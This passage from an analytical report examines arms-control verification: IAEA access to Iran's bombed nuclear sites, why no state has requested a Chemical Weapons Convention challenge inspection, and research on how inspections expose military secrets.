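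Iran applied the Protocol again from January 2016 as part of its 2015 nuclear deal with the major powers, which limited its enrichment in return for sanctions relief. President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had been reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits. Iran kept applying the Protocol for almost three more years.

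While Iran was applying the Additional Protocol, the IAEA used it to investigate old sites there. Israeli agents had stolen a large archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran in 2018, and Israel shared material from the archive with the agency. Inspectors took samples at three sites that Iran had never declared and found uranium particles at each. Iran had kept them out of two of these sites for months in 2020.

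In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist whom Western governments regarded as the head of Iran's former weapons programme. Iran blamed Israel. Parliament quickly passed a law ordering the government to stop applying the Protocol unless sanctions were lifted, and the government stopped on 23 February 2021, more than four years before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear plants. Some news reports wrongly give the year as 2023, perhaps because Iran barred several experienced inspectors that September. Fear of targeting may have contributed to the decision after Fakhrizadeh's death, but the law itself was about sanctions.

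### The bombing and the loss of access

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States struck the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran's parliament then voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors left the country in early July.

Inspectors returned in stages. On 9 September, IAEA head Rafael Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections after the attacks. By November, according to the IAEA (2025), inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities but none of the bombed ones, and Iran had not reported what had happened to the nuclear material there. When the agency's board demanded this information later that month, Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.

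The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. In June the United States and Iran held talks in Switzerland, and Vice President JD Vance announced that Iran would let inspectors return. Iran's foreign ministry said the next day that it had no plans for them to inspect the bombed sites (Deccan Chronicle's *Iran Bars UN Nuclear Inspectors From Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026)). Grossi insisted that inspections were "going to happen", citing a memorandum that Washington and Tehran had signed (Euronews' *IAEA chief says nuclear inspections of Iran's enrichment sites 'going to happen'* (2026)).

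The IAEA had not inspected Iran's attacked nuclear sites by late November. In August Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said no one could enter until there was an approved procedure for inspecting sites in wartime (Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026)). In November Iran told the agency that talks on resuming inspections could not proceed while Trump was threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities, but reaffirmed its commitment to resume safeguards once conditions allowed (Associated Press report in Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026)). On 30 November Deccan Chronicle's *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes* (2026) reported another refusal.

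Iran has not shut inspectors out completely. They inspected the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which runs on Russian fuel, from 12 to 15 September.

### What Iran accuses the agency of

Iran was making such accusations well before the bombing. In September 2012 Fereydoun Abbasi, then head of its atomic energy organisation, told the IAEA's annual conference that saboteurs might have infiltrated the agency. He said that explosions had cut the power lines to Fordow a month earlier, and that inspectors had asked the next morning for an unannounced visit. The timing is weak evidence at most, because inspectors visited Fordow often.

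The charges became more specific in June 2025. Shortly before the Israeli attack, Iran announced that its intelligence service had obtained a large collection of Israeli documents. Iranian media said the documents showed that the agency had passed confidential Iranian letters to Israel, along with the names of scientists whom Israel later killed. The agency's standing answer to such charges is that its staff have a duty to protect what states tell it in confidence. Outsiders have not been able to authenticate the documents, so there is still no good public evidence that IAEA inspectors spied in Iran. (Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that the agency would never have tolerated inspectors with a second employer "if we had known it". That is about as much as any head of an inspectorate can honestly say.)

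Israel and the United States had other ways to learn most of what they needed. The UN Security Council had publicly named some Iranian nuclear scientists, including Fakhrizadeh, on its sanctions lists. Western intelligence services knew about Fordow before Iran declared it in 2009. The theft of Iran's nuclear archive shows that Israel could operate effectively in Tehran without help from inspectors, and Israel then gave the IAEA information from the archive.

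However, some inspection data did reach Iran's enemies through the IAEA's normal reporting. The agency sends its confidential reports on Iran to its member states, including Israel and the United States. Before the war, these reports gave the size of Iran's uranium stocks and the number of centrifuges at its plants. The contents don't stay confidential for long. The Associated Press, for example, saw the November 2026 report the day it went out. Such figures are probably more useful for deciding whether and when to attack than for aiming a bomb.

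Iran expressed a similar worry in a 2026 letter to the IAEA, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. An inspector who knew where Iran kept its uranium would be an obvious person to approach for such information.

Iranian officials also say that the agency gave Israel a pretext, because the board's finding came a day before the attack. Grossi answered that the decision to attack was political, and that his agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations in November 2024, seven months before the attack, and had first planned to strike in April 2025. If his account is true, the attack did not depend on the board's finding, though the finding may have made it easier to justify.

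### What the agency cannot verify

Iran may also have refused because it had something to hide. Concerns about its openness predate the bombing. The agency and Western governments say that Iran had an organised nuclear weapons programme until 2003. Iran did not disclose the Fordow plant until foreign intelligence services had found it. Two weeks before the attack, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) repeated the board's "profound concern" that Iran was still not cooperating fully on questions that had been open since 2019.

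The agency's most urgent concern is a stock of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, which needs little further enrichment to reach the 90 per cent that weapons designers prefer. If all of it is at 60 per cent, it contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. By the agency's measure of 25 kilograms per bomb, that would be enough for ten bombs, the number Grossi has also given. Inspectors should check such material every month. By mid-November 2026 they had not seen it for about 17 months, and the agency called the lack of information "a matter of proliferation concern".

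In June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit on the day the attack began, but they cancelled. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is, so it cannot have given the location to anyone. It also does not know whether the plant contains nuclear material, and cannot rule out that Iran is enriching uranium there.

The uranium may lie under rubble, or Iran may have moved it. A government would keep inspectors away from it whether it feared another air raid or was preparing a bomb. Iran's earlier concealment makes bomb preparation harder to dismiss than it would be for a country like Brazil.

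### When inspectors need to know the location

Iran and the IAEA were already arguing about what inspectors could see, and since the bombing they have also argued about what might happen to a site after inspectors have seen it.

Managed access does little to help with this. Brazil could hide its centrifuges behind panels because inspectors only had to account for the uranium. In Iran, inspectors need to find the uranium, and anyone who verifies it on the spot learns its location, which is what Iran most wants to hide from an attacker. Iran could bring the material to a neutral place for weighing, but satellites might follow the trucks.

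The agency can offer to keep the location secret, but only the United States and Israel can promise not to bomb it. The dispute about access has therefore become one about security guarantees between governments that were recently at war. Iran asks for an end to the threats, a condemnation of the attacks and rules for inspection in wartime. Reza Najafi, its ambassador to the agency, argues that blaming Iran for the disruption reverses cause and effect (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)). Washington is unlikely to give up the threat of force until the missing uranium, enough for ten bombs, is accounted for.

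Iran's argument has weaknesses. Its safeguards agreement has no exception for war, and the threat has no obvious end date, so the argument could justify keeping inspectors out for decades. The September inspection at Bushehr also shows that inspection is feasible in at least one place. The agency has proposed "technical and gradual measures" to bring inspectors back. These could begin at sites that no one would have reason to bomb, but inspectors would eventually need access to the uranium.

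Years earlier, Blix had said that North Korea and Iran should receive assurances against attack in return for accepting inspections, and that frequent American threats undermined the effort (OC Weekly). Yet he also said that the threat of force had got his inspectors into Iraq in 2002. Such a threat gives a government a reason to admit inspectors only if it believes that a clean result will prevent the attack. Iranian officials watched neighboring Iraq admit inspectors, who found no banned weapons of mass destruction, and then be invaded less than four months after the first inspection.

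## Why has no state requested a chemical weapons challenge inspection?

Governments have accused each other of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention many times since it came into force in 1997, but none of its 193 members has used its right to request a challenge inspection. Here the accusers have held back, whereas Iraq and Iran had reasons to keep inspectors out of their own countries.

### From request to report

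A government that suspects another of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention can begin by asking it questions. Article IX of the convention encourages members to consult each other first, and gives a member ten days to answer a question about its compliance. The suspicious government can also go through the OPCW's Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, and ask for a group of experts to examine the evidence. If the doubt remains after 60 days, it can request a special session of all the members. None of these steps is compulsory, so a government can request a challenge inspection without taking them.

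The request must name the country, the point of entry, the size and type of the site, and the suspected violation, and include the information behind the suspicion. The requesting state can give the exact location later. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, part of its Verification Annex, sets most of the time limits.

Suppose a neighbour accuses Norland, the invented country, of making nerve agent in its workshop on an army base. The neighbour requests a challenge inspection on Monday morning, and the OPCW tells Norland the location at noon. The inspectors land 12 hours later, and Norland then uses all the time the rules allow.

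| Step | Time limit | In Norland |
|---|---|---|
| The OPCW acknowledges the request | 1 hour after receiving it | Monday morning |
| The Executive Council can vote to stop the inspection | 12 hours after receiving the request | Monday evening |
| The OPCW tells the host which site it will inspect | At least 12 hours before the inspectors land | Monday noon |
| The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after landing | Tuesday noon |
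| The host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another | 24 hours after landing | End of Tuesday |
| The host brings the inspectors to the site | 36 hours after landing | Wednesday noon |
| Talks about the perimeter end | 72 hours after the inspectors reach the site | Saturday noon |
| The host gives access inside the perimeter | 108 hours after landing | Saturday noon |
| The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it | 84 hours | End of the next Tuesday |
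| The inspectors submit a preliminary report | 72 hours after returning to their base | Around the next weekend |
| The host receives the draft final report | 20 days after the inspection | About three weeks later |
| The inspectors submit the final report | 30 days after the inspection | About a month later |

The Executive Council can stop an inspection only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention. At least 31 of its 41 members, three-quarters of the full membership, have to vote against it. The accuser and the accused may not take part, so only 39 members can vote if both sit on the council. The inspection then goes ahead if nine of them decline to oppose it. Western countries hold ten of the seats, so an American request would need hardly any support from other regions.

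The perimeter is the line around the area that the inspectors want to examine. If Norland dislikes the requested line, it can propose another, but the new line must enclose the whole of the original area. Norland can therefore gain time by keeping the inspectors further from the buildings while the two sides argue. After 72 hours Norland's line becomes final, but Norland must still give access to the area inside the original one.

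The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* describes challenge inspections as "any time, any place". That is accurate about the place, but five days can pass between the notice and the inspectors' entry. The Additional Protocol normally requires only 24 hours' notice of a visit. For part of the delay, from Monday noon to Tuesday noon, nobody has to record what leaves the Norland base, though a satellite might be watching. Once the inspectors arrive, they can photograph traffic, check lorries, and take samples of air and soil in a band up to 50 metres wide around the perimeter. They may not search people or private cars leaving the base.

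Five days would probably be too short to remove a production plant and every chemical trace of it, but plenty of time to drive away a few barrels. The deadlines are shorter for most sites that the host has declared, where inspectors must reach the perimeter within 24 hours and the briefing before they enter can last no more than three hours.

Inside the perimeter, the host can use managed access, which lets it remove papers, cover equipment, switch off computers and limit chemical analysis to whether certain listed substances are present. It can also let the inspectors choose a number of buildings at random instead of opening all of them. The treaty expressly lets the host protect national security, which is more than the Additional Protocol offers to armed forces. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered is unrelated to the accusation.

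Other rules limit what can leak. No citizen of the accusing or the accused state may serve on the team, and inspectors may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. But the accusing state can propose an observer, who may talk to its embassy throughout the inspection. The accused state can refuse the observer, but the final report will mention the refusal.

The final report goes to all members. The Executive Council considers whether the accused state broke the convention and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. The penalty for abuse is light. The council considers whether the accuser should pay some or all of the inspection's cost, so a rich government could make an unfounded request without much worry about the expense.

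### How Washington became more cautious

In April 1984 Vice President George H. W. Bush presented an American draft treaty in Geneva that would have let inspectors into government sites at 24 hours' notice, with no right of refusal. Critics suspected that Washington expected Moscow to reject it. Limiting inspections to government sites also suited the United States, because the Soviet government owned its country's chemical industry while most American plants were private. American negotiators extended the proposal to private sites in 1986.

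In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted challenge inspections with no right of refusal. American officials now had to seriously consider the prospect of foreign inspectors at their own weapons laboratories, aircraft factories and intelligence sites, most of which had nothing to do with chemical weapons. The defence and intelligence agencies pressed for limits on inspections.

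Britain had been running practice inspections at its own military sites to learn how to protect secrets during a visit, and this work shaped the rules on managed access. In July 1991 the United States joined Australia, Britain and Japan in proposing a weaker procedure that gave the host more time and more control over what inspectors could see. The treaty, completed the next year, kept the right to go to any site but gave the host days to prepare and wide powers to conceal things from inspectors.

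The United States wanted very intrusive inspections when it was thinking mainly about Soviet sites, but wanted limits once it had to think about its own. Growing fear of Soviet cheating does not explain this change, because relations with Moscow were improving during these years.

Congress added further limits in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which put the treaty into American law. The president may refuse any inspection in the United States that he determines may threaten national security interests. Samples that inspectors collect in the United States may not go to a laboratory abroad. If a site's owner does not consent to a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause.

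The warrant rule has some basis in the treaty, which lets a host take account of its constitutional limits on searches. The president's power to refuse an inspection has no basis in the treaty, because Article IX obliges every member to permit a challenge inspection and only the Executive Council can stop one. A president who used this power would break the treaty, even though the refusal would be legal under domestic law.

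The rule on samples weakens the evidence that an inspection in the United States could produce. The OPCW can test samples on the spot in a mobile laboratory or send them to a network of approved laboratories, but any further analysis of American samples would have to take place in the United States. If an American laboratory found no trace of chemical weapons in samples from an American base, a hostile government could easily dismiss the result.

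### What governments have done instead

The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference, confirms that no member had requested a challenge inspection by October 2025. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) covers the period up to March 2026. In it, Fernando Arias, then the organisation's head, reviewed the disputes over Ukraine, Sudan and the death of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. He described visits, letters and consultations, but no challenge inspection. No request has come to light since.

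The United States began accusing Iran of violating the convention soon after it came into force. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002), the record of a workshop in Washington, notes that Iran denied the charge and that the United States never tried to settle it with a challenge inspection. The US government instead put its suspicions in intelligence reports to Congress and in public statements.

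A request seemed possible in January 2002, when John Bolton, the American official responsible for arms control, called challenge inspections a "flexible and indispensable tool" and rejected the view that asking for one was an abuse of power, but he did not then request one. In November 2018 the American ambassador to the OPCW again accused Iran of hiding parts of a chemical weapons programme, but again no request followed. Cuba had accused the United States of a violation at the American base at Guantánamo Bay, according to Tucker, but it made no request either.

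On 7 April 2018 a Syrian government helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on a residential building in Douma, near Damascus, killing about 43 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. In *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greengarden asks why governments that knew enough to bomb these sites had not asked the OPCW to inspect them.

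One target was the Barzah research centre, outside Damascus. The OPCW was already inspecting it twice a year under a decision of November 2016. At the latest inspection, in November 2017, inspectors found none of the treaty's listed chemicals in their samples and saw nothing that broke the rules. Greengarden thinks this makes Barzah a doubtful target. But he also points out that Syria had more than five weeks to prepare for the first inspection, in early 2017, partly because it asked for a postponement. In a challenge inspection, Syria would have had to let inspectors in within five days of the notice, if they had landed 12 hours after it was given.

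The OPCW sent a fact-finding mission to Douma instead. The mission collected samples and interviewed witnesses, and in March 2019 it reported reasonable grounds to conclude that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. It had no authority to name the culprit. But in June 2018 the OPCW's member states had given its staff the power to identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria, and in January 2023 a separate team held the Syrian air force responsible.

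A challenge inspection in Syria might not have added much. The decisions that accompanied Syria's false declaration in 2013 already required it to give inspectors access to any site, so the difficulty was getting the government to comply. Chlorine is also a common industrial chemical, so finding cylinders of it in a laboratory would prove little unless inspectors could show what they were for.

In March 2018, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with Novichok, a nerve agent first developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russia and asked the OPCW for a technical assistance visit, in which experts collect samples and give advice in the country that requests them. The experts confirmed Britain's identification of the poison but did not investigate where it came from. British officials pointed to a Russian research institute at Shikhany,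 on the Volga, but did not request an inspection there.

Germany also asked the OPCW for help after Navalny was poisoned with a similar agent in 2020. In October 2021, 45 countries used the milder part of Article IX to question Russia about the case. Russia replied within the ten-day limit, mostly with questions of its own. After Navalny's death in a Russian prison in 2024, five European governments investigated again. In February 2026 they announced that he had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs. Arias replied that using any toxic chemical to kill someone breaks the convention, and left the next step to the members.

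Each side in the war in Ukraine has accused the other of breaking the Chemical Weapons Convention. OPCW experts have made three technical assistance visits to Ukraine, and in several cases they confirmed that samples from the battlefield contained CS, a riot control agent that the convention bans in war. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* supported Ukrainian-led efforts to identify those responsible, with technical help from the OPCW.

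Russia asked for a technical assistance visit of its own in July 2025 and was still discussing the terms with the OPCW in March 2026. Фенин (2026), in the Izvestia article *Следствие везли*, reported in November that Moscow expected the experts in 2027. Russia could instead have requested a challenge inspection in Ukraine, which would have required inspectors to arrive as soon as possible.

Experts on a technical assistance visit go to the country that asked for help, so they can identify the poison in a victim's blood but cannot search the laboratory that made it. Britain learned what had poisoned the Skripals without any inspector visiting Shikhany. Only a challenge inspection would oblige an unwilling government to open such a site.

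In 2025 the United States accused Sudan's government of using chemical weapons in the country's civil war. The parties have since been in dialogue under Article IX. By March 2026 the OPCW had received no request for further action that its Director-General, Fernando Arias, considered sufficiently substantiated. He reminded the members that his staff could not act on their own initiative.

In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), Arias explained that the OPCW's staff cannot start any investigation, even when an allegation is credible, so one government always has to accuse another. The IAEA, by contrast, itself asked for a special inspection in 1993 when North Korea's declaration failed the agency's tests, and North Korea refused.

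### Why an accuser might hold back

The workshop Tucker describes used an invented case to explore what an accuser would have to weigh. The United States suspects a factory complex of making nerve agent. Its sources include an American doctor who met a worker, an intercepted telephone call in which two managers argue about missing chemicals, and infrared images of unusual activity at night. A request for an inspection has to include the information behind the suspicion, but mentioning the missing chemicals would reveal to the managers that someone is listening to their calls, and mentioning the worker could help his employer find him.

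Fear of exposing sources may explain why the United States did not request an inspection of Iran, since much of the evidence behind its accusations was secret. It is a weaker explanation for Douma, because the missile strikes revealed to Syria which buildings the allies suspected, as a request would have. An accuser can also protect its sources by revealing only its weaker evidence, although opponents can then more easily call the request frivolous.

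An unsuccessful search could also help the accused state. Tucker warns that inspectors are unlikely to find a "smoking gun", such as shells full of nerve agent, and may have to rely on a pattern of smaller discrepancies. Suppose, using guessed figures, that the accusing government is 60 per cent sure that a site makes chemical weapons, and that inspectors would have a 40 per cent chance of finding proof if the site did make them. If they found nothing, the government should still be about 47 per cent sure, but the accused state would announce that the inspectors had cleared it.

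In 1993, before the convention came into force, the United States alleged that a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. A search in a Saudi port found none, and China demanded an apology. Earlier inspections at Barzah had also found no violations, but the United States and its allies still bombed the site. An empty search therefore does more harm to a government that needs to persuade others than to one that is prepared to act alone.

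Tucker also mentions the risk of retaliation. If the United States requested an inspection in Iran, Iran or a friendly state could request one at an American weapons laboratory. The voting rule that makes an American request hard to stop would also protect the Iranian one. The 1998 law gives the president a way to refuse, but using it would embarrass the United States just after it had demanded access to another country's sites.

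The threat of a retaliatory inspection matters less to countries with few military secrets. Some of them are close allies of the United States or Britain and could have requested an inspection on their ally's behalf. None has, though a small country may lack the intelligence to support a request, and a powerful opponent could punish it in other ways.

A powerful ally cannot easily block a challenge inspection. Russia has a veto in the UN Security Council but not in the OPCW, so it could not have blocked an inspection in Syria without the votes of 30 other members of the OPCW's Executive Council. Its help would have mattered more afterwards, when other governments wanted to punish Syria. The OPCW's members took away Syria's voting rights in 2021 and restored them in July 2026 under the new government, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*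 (2026). If the likely penalty for a proven violation is the loss of a vote, an accuser may decide that requesting an inspection is not worth the trouble.

Milder tools also cost less and cause less diplomatic trouble. The OPCW lists special missions over the past decade in Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Over the same period, no state requested a challenge inspection or the convention's other formal procedure, an investigation of alleged use. Governments were willing to involve the inspectorate but preferred arrangements they could shape to the case. This probably best explains the response to the Salisbury attack, since Britain's immediate need was independent confirmation of the poison's identity. It explains less well the absence of requests to inspect a suspected secret factory, which a technical assistance visit to the accuser's own territory cannot reach.

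None of these explanations covers every case. In every case, though, the accuser would have taken on the risks immediately, while the benefit depended on what inspectors found in 84 hours and how other governments responded. The lack of any precedent adds to the risk. Tucker expected the first challenge inspection to set the tone for all later ones, so a failure would damage the whole system as well as the accuser. Every government therefore has a reason to wait for another to go first.

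### Deterrence or paralysis?

The right to request an inspection may have deterred violations without anyone using it. A government considering a secret chemical weapons plant has to reckon with inspectors arriving at short notice, and this might persuade it not to build one.

The absence of requests cannot show whether the threat of inspection has stopped any government from building a chemical weapons plant. The record would contain no requests if the threat had stopped ten governments. It would also contain none if the threat had stopped nobody and ten governments had secret plants, provided their rivals either did not suspect the plants or were too cautious to request an inspection.

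Libya shows that a violation can go unsuspected. It joined the convention in 2004 and declared a stock of mustard agent, but Muammar Gaddafi's government kept some of its chemical weapons back. No state had requested a challenge inspection by the time the new government declared them, after Gaddafi's fall in 2011. The threat of an inspection failed to deter at least two members, Libya and Syria, from making incomplete declarations, although it may have deterred others without anyone knowing.

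The disputes over Iran, Syria and Russia are more informative than the fact that the total number of requests is zero. In each, at least one government publicly claimed to have good evidence of a violation and still did not request an inspection. One would expect such hesitation if the procedure were paralysed, and each case gives the next potential violator more reason to think that inspectors will not come. At the 2002 workshop, more than 24 years ago, Tucker reported that officials and analysts were concerned the right would lose its credibility unless someone used it soon.

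By 2002, Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States had held practice inspections, which suggests that they took the possibility of a real one seriously. The British organisers concluded that inspectors can be given some form of access to any building, however sensitive. They also found that inspectors became suspicious when their hosts were too helpful. But the practice teams had only about ten members, and a large military or industrial site might need many more.

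Other preparations have been patchy. By the end of May 2025, according to the OPCW, 51 of the 193 members had still not named the airports or other entry points that inspectors should use, as the convention requires. 107 members had supplied no information about the radio frequencies available to an inspection team. Some of these are small countries that forgot to submit the information, but the gaps suggest that many governments do not expect inspectors to arrive at 12 hours' notice.

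Lack of money is a newer problem. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported in November that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full contribution. Sabrina Dallafior, who now heads the organisation, told staff that operational activities would pause in December. A government can ask the OPCW whether it is ready before submitting a request, but one that asked in December 2026 might well receive a discouraging answer. Potential violators can also read about the shortfall and the pause.

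### The inspections that industry accepts

Although no state has requested a challenge inspection, routine inspections are common. By the end of August 2025, the OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries, an average of about 170 a year. The annual number was 241 before the Covid pandemic and 200 in 2024. The OPCW had also carried out 3,518 inspections related to chemical weapons themselves, such as checks on the destruction of old stocks.

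Companies know roughly what to expect from a routine visit. Inspectors give many ordinary chemical plants five days' notice and stay no more than 24 hours. They compare the plant with its declaration and look for signs of the most dangerous listed chemicals. At plants that handle more sensitive chemicals, inspectors give less notice and can stay up to four days, usually under an agreement that settles in advance what they will see.

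The chemical industry also helped design the system. Companies in several countries hosted trial inspections during the negotiations, and their trade associations advised governments on how to protect commercial secrets. The companies had a financial reason to want the treaty, because members may not trade certain chemicals with countries outside it. In 1997 the main association of American chemical manufacturers campaigned for the Senate to approve the treaty, because its members preferred some inspections to losing foreign customers.

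Routine inspections carry little political risk, which is probably at least as important as their limited scope. The OPCW chooses plants under agreed rules, so a visit to a German paint factory does not mean that anyone suspects Germany of making nerve agent. No government has to reveal intelligence, risk the embarrassment of a search that finds nothing, or invite retaliation. An AI agreement could do the same by having certain events trigger an inspection automatically. This would not solve the problem of undeclared sites, because a secret site would never be selected.

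## Why does proof of compliance also reveal secrets?

A paint factory can admit chemical weapons inspectors at little risk because it has few military secrets. An army base or missile plant has many, and inspectors looking for banned weapons there will also see ordinary ones, as Hans Blix said of Iraq.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this overlap is a major reason why states seldom limit their weapons. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals could often keep the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing on limits. Coe and Vaynman find that the fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, only partly explains why they don't, because a government can show that it is complying by letting the other side inspect. If inspectors could go everywhere, neither side would need to trust the other.

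Governments refuse that much access, they argue, because it would help an enemy. Monitoring must therefore catch cheating early enough to deter it. But it must not reveal so much that the state receiving the information would gain more by attacking, or by building up its own forces, than by keeping the agreement. Sometimes no amount of access meets both requirements.

Coe and Vaynman set this out in a mathematical model of two states. The first can invest in developing new weapons, though the effort may fail. The second watches for signs of this and can respond with war, sanctions or its own arms build-up. The first state decides whether to admit monitors, who make cheating easier to detect but also improve the second state's prospects in a war.

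If satellites and spies can detect cheating well enough, the two states can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise they need inspections, and can agree only if the inspections reveal little of military use. If inspections revealed nothing of military use, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With enough access, the watching state would learn of any cheating at once and be no worse off than without a deal, while both would save the cost of an arms race. So in the model, fear of cheating prevents a deal only when the inspections needed to detect cheating would reveal too many military secrets.

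The difficulty depends partly on what the agreement limits. Inspectors would check a ban on producing uranium or plutonium for bombs by visiting a few large plants, but they might have to visit many military bases to check a ban on assembling bombs from that material. A limit of zero weapons also needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden weapons matter more when the other side has none.

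### Warships, aircraft and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War. In 1922 and 1930 the main naval powers agreed to limit their large warships, without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in an open shipyard, and the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear of a new one.

The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but never agreed on any. France insisted on inspections because factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. Britain refused, partly because it was weaker than it looked. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some of its stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. Britain had promised to help defend France against a German attack, and officials feared that France would stop believing the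 promise if it saw how low the stocks were.

Coe and Vaynman think inspections could have verified limits on armies and air forces, because British and French officials believed Allied supervision had worked in Germany after the First World War. Those officials overestimated how well it had worked. By the mid-1920s Germany was secretly training military pilots in the Soviet Union, where Allied inspectors could not go.

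The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can reduce exposure. The missiles it covered were small and mobile, so satellites could not track them reliably. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but American officials later realised what Soviet inspectors could demand in return. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman report that critics nicknamed the proposal "Fruit Loops" because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended no inspections at all.

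The hardest problem was a Soviet factory that made both a banned missile, the SS-20, and a permitted one, the SS-25. The two missiles had identical first stages. Opening every container at the factory gate would have revealed far more about the SS-25 than the Soviet Union would accept, so American engineers developed an X-ray scanner that measured the second stage through the container. Inspectors learned which missile was leaving and little else, although Soviet officials later complained that the images were a few centimetres larger than agreed.

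The private documents are the strongest part of this evidence, since a government has less reason to invent a fear of spying in a secret memo than in a speech. But there are few cases, and Coe and Vaynman selected them. They note that the arms races in these cases account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure indicates how important the cases are, not how much of the spending resulted from fear of exposure.

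### When civilian and military uses look alike

Almost every military technology has some civilian use, but this causes more trouble for some agreements than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain the difference with two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. It depends on the size and appearance of the equipment, how states make and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology.

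When distinguishability is low, inspectors need more access, and when integration is high, each visit exposes more. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: several agreements | Warships: agreements checked by each state's own intelligence |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite weapons: talks but no agreement |

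The nuclear case helps to explain why most states accepted the IAEA's inspectors. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so someone has to go inside to check. But a nuclear plant usually stands apart from other military and industrial work, and a visit reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear technology, but they did not mention any wider military risk. They also saw that inspections would reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb. (Brazil's submarine reactor is an exception to this isolation, since it is both a nuclear and a naval secret.)

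Anti-satellite weapons are the clearest example from the dead zone. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans replied that the shuttle was not a weapon, but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify, and that the information disclosed by inspections could create "an unacceptable risk". The two governments signed an agreement on long-range missiles in June 1979, while the satellite talks were failing, so general hostility does not fully explain the failure.

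Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 military technologies, which they divided into 29 episodes because some of the technologies changed over time. They rate 23 episodes as strong support for their theory, one as moderate support, five as neutral and none as evidence against it. The result is impressive, but they classified both the technologies and the outcomes themselves. Only five episodes fall in the dead zone, and one of them is motor vehicles. States do not seem to have tried to negotiate a limit on motor vehicles, so the absence of an agreement may just mean that nobody wanted one.

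It is hard to isolate a single cause for the superpowers' agreement to limit long-range missiles. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but the two sides agreed on limits in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that American intelligence had already found the main Soviet launch sites by 1962, when the same rockets and pads served both warheads and spacecraft. By the early 1970s, military missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and still used open pads. Better satellites and this separation of military from space rockets probably both helped. Coe and Vaynman mention a third probable factor in their appendix, which is that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer missiles than the United States.

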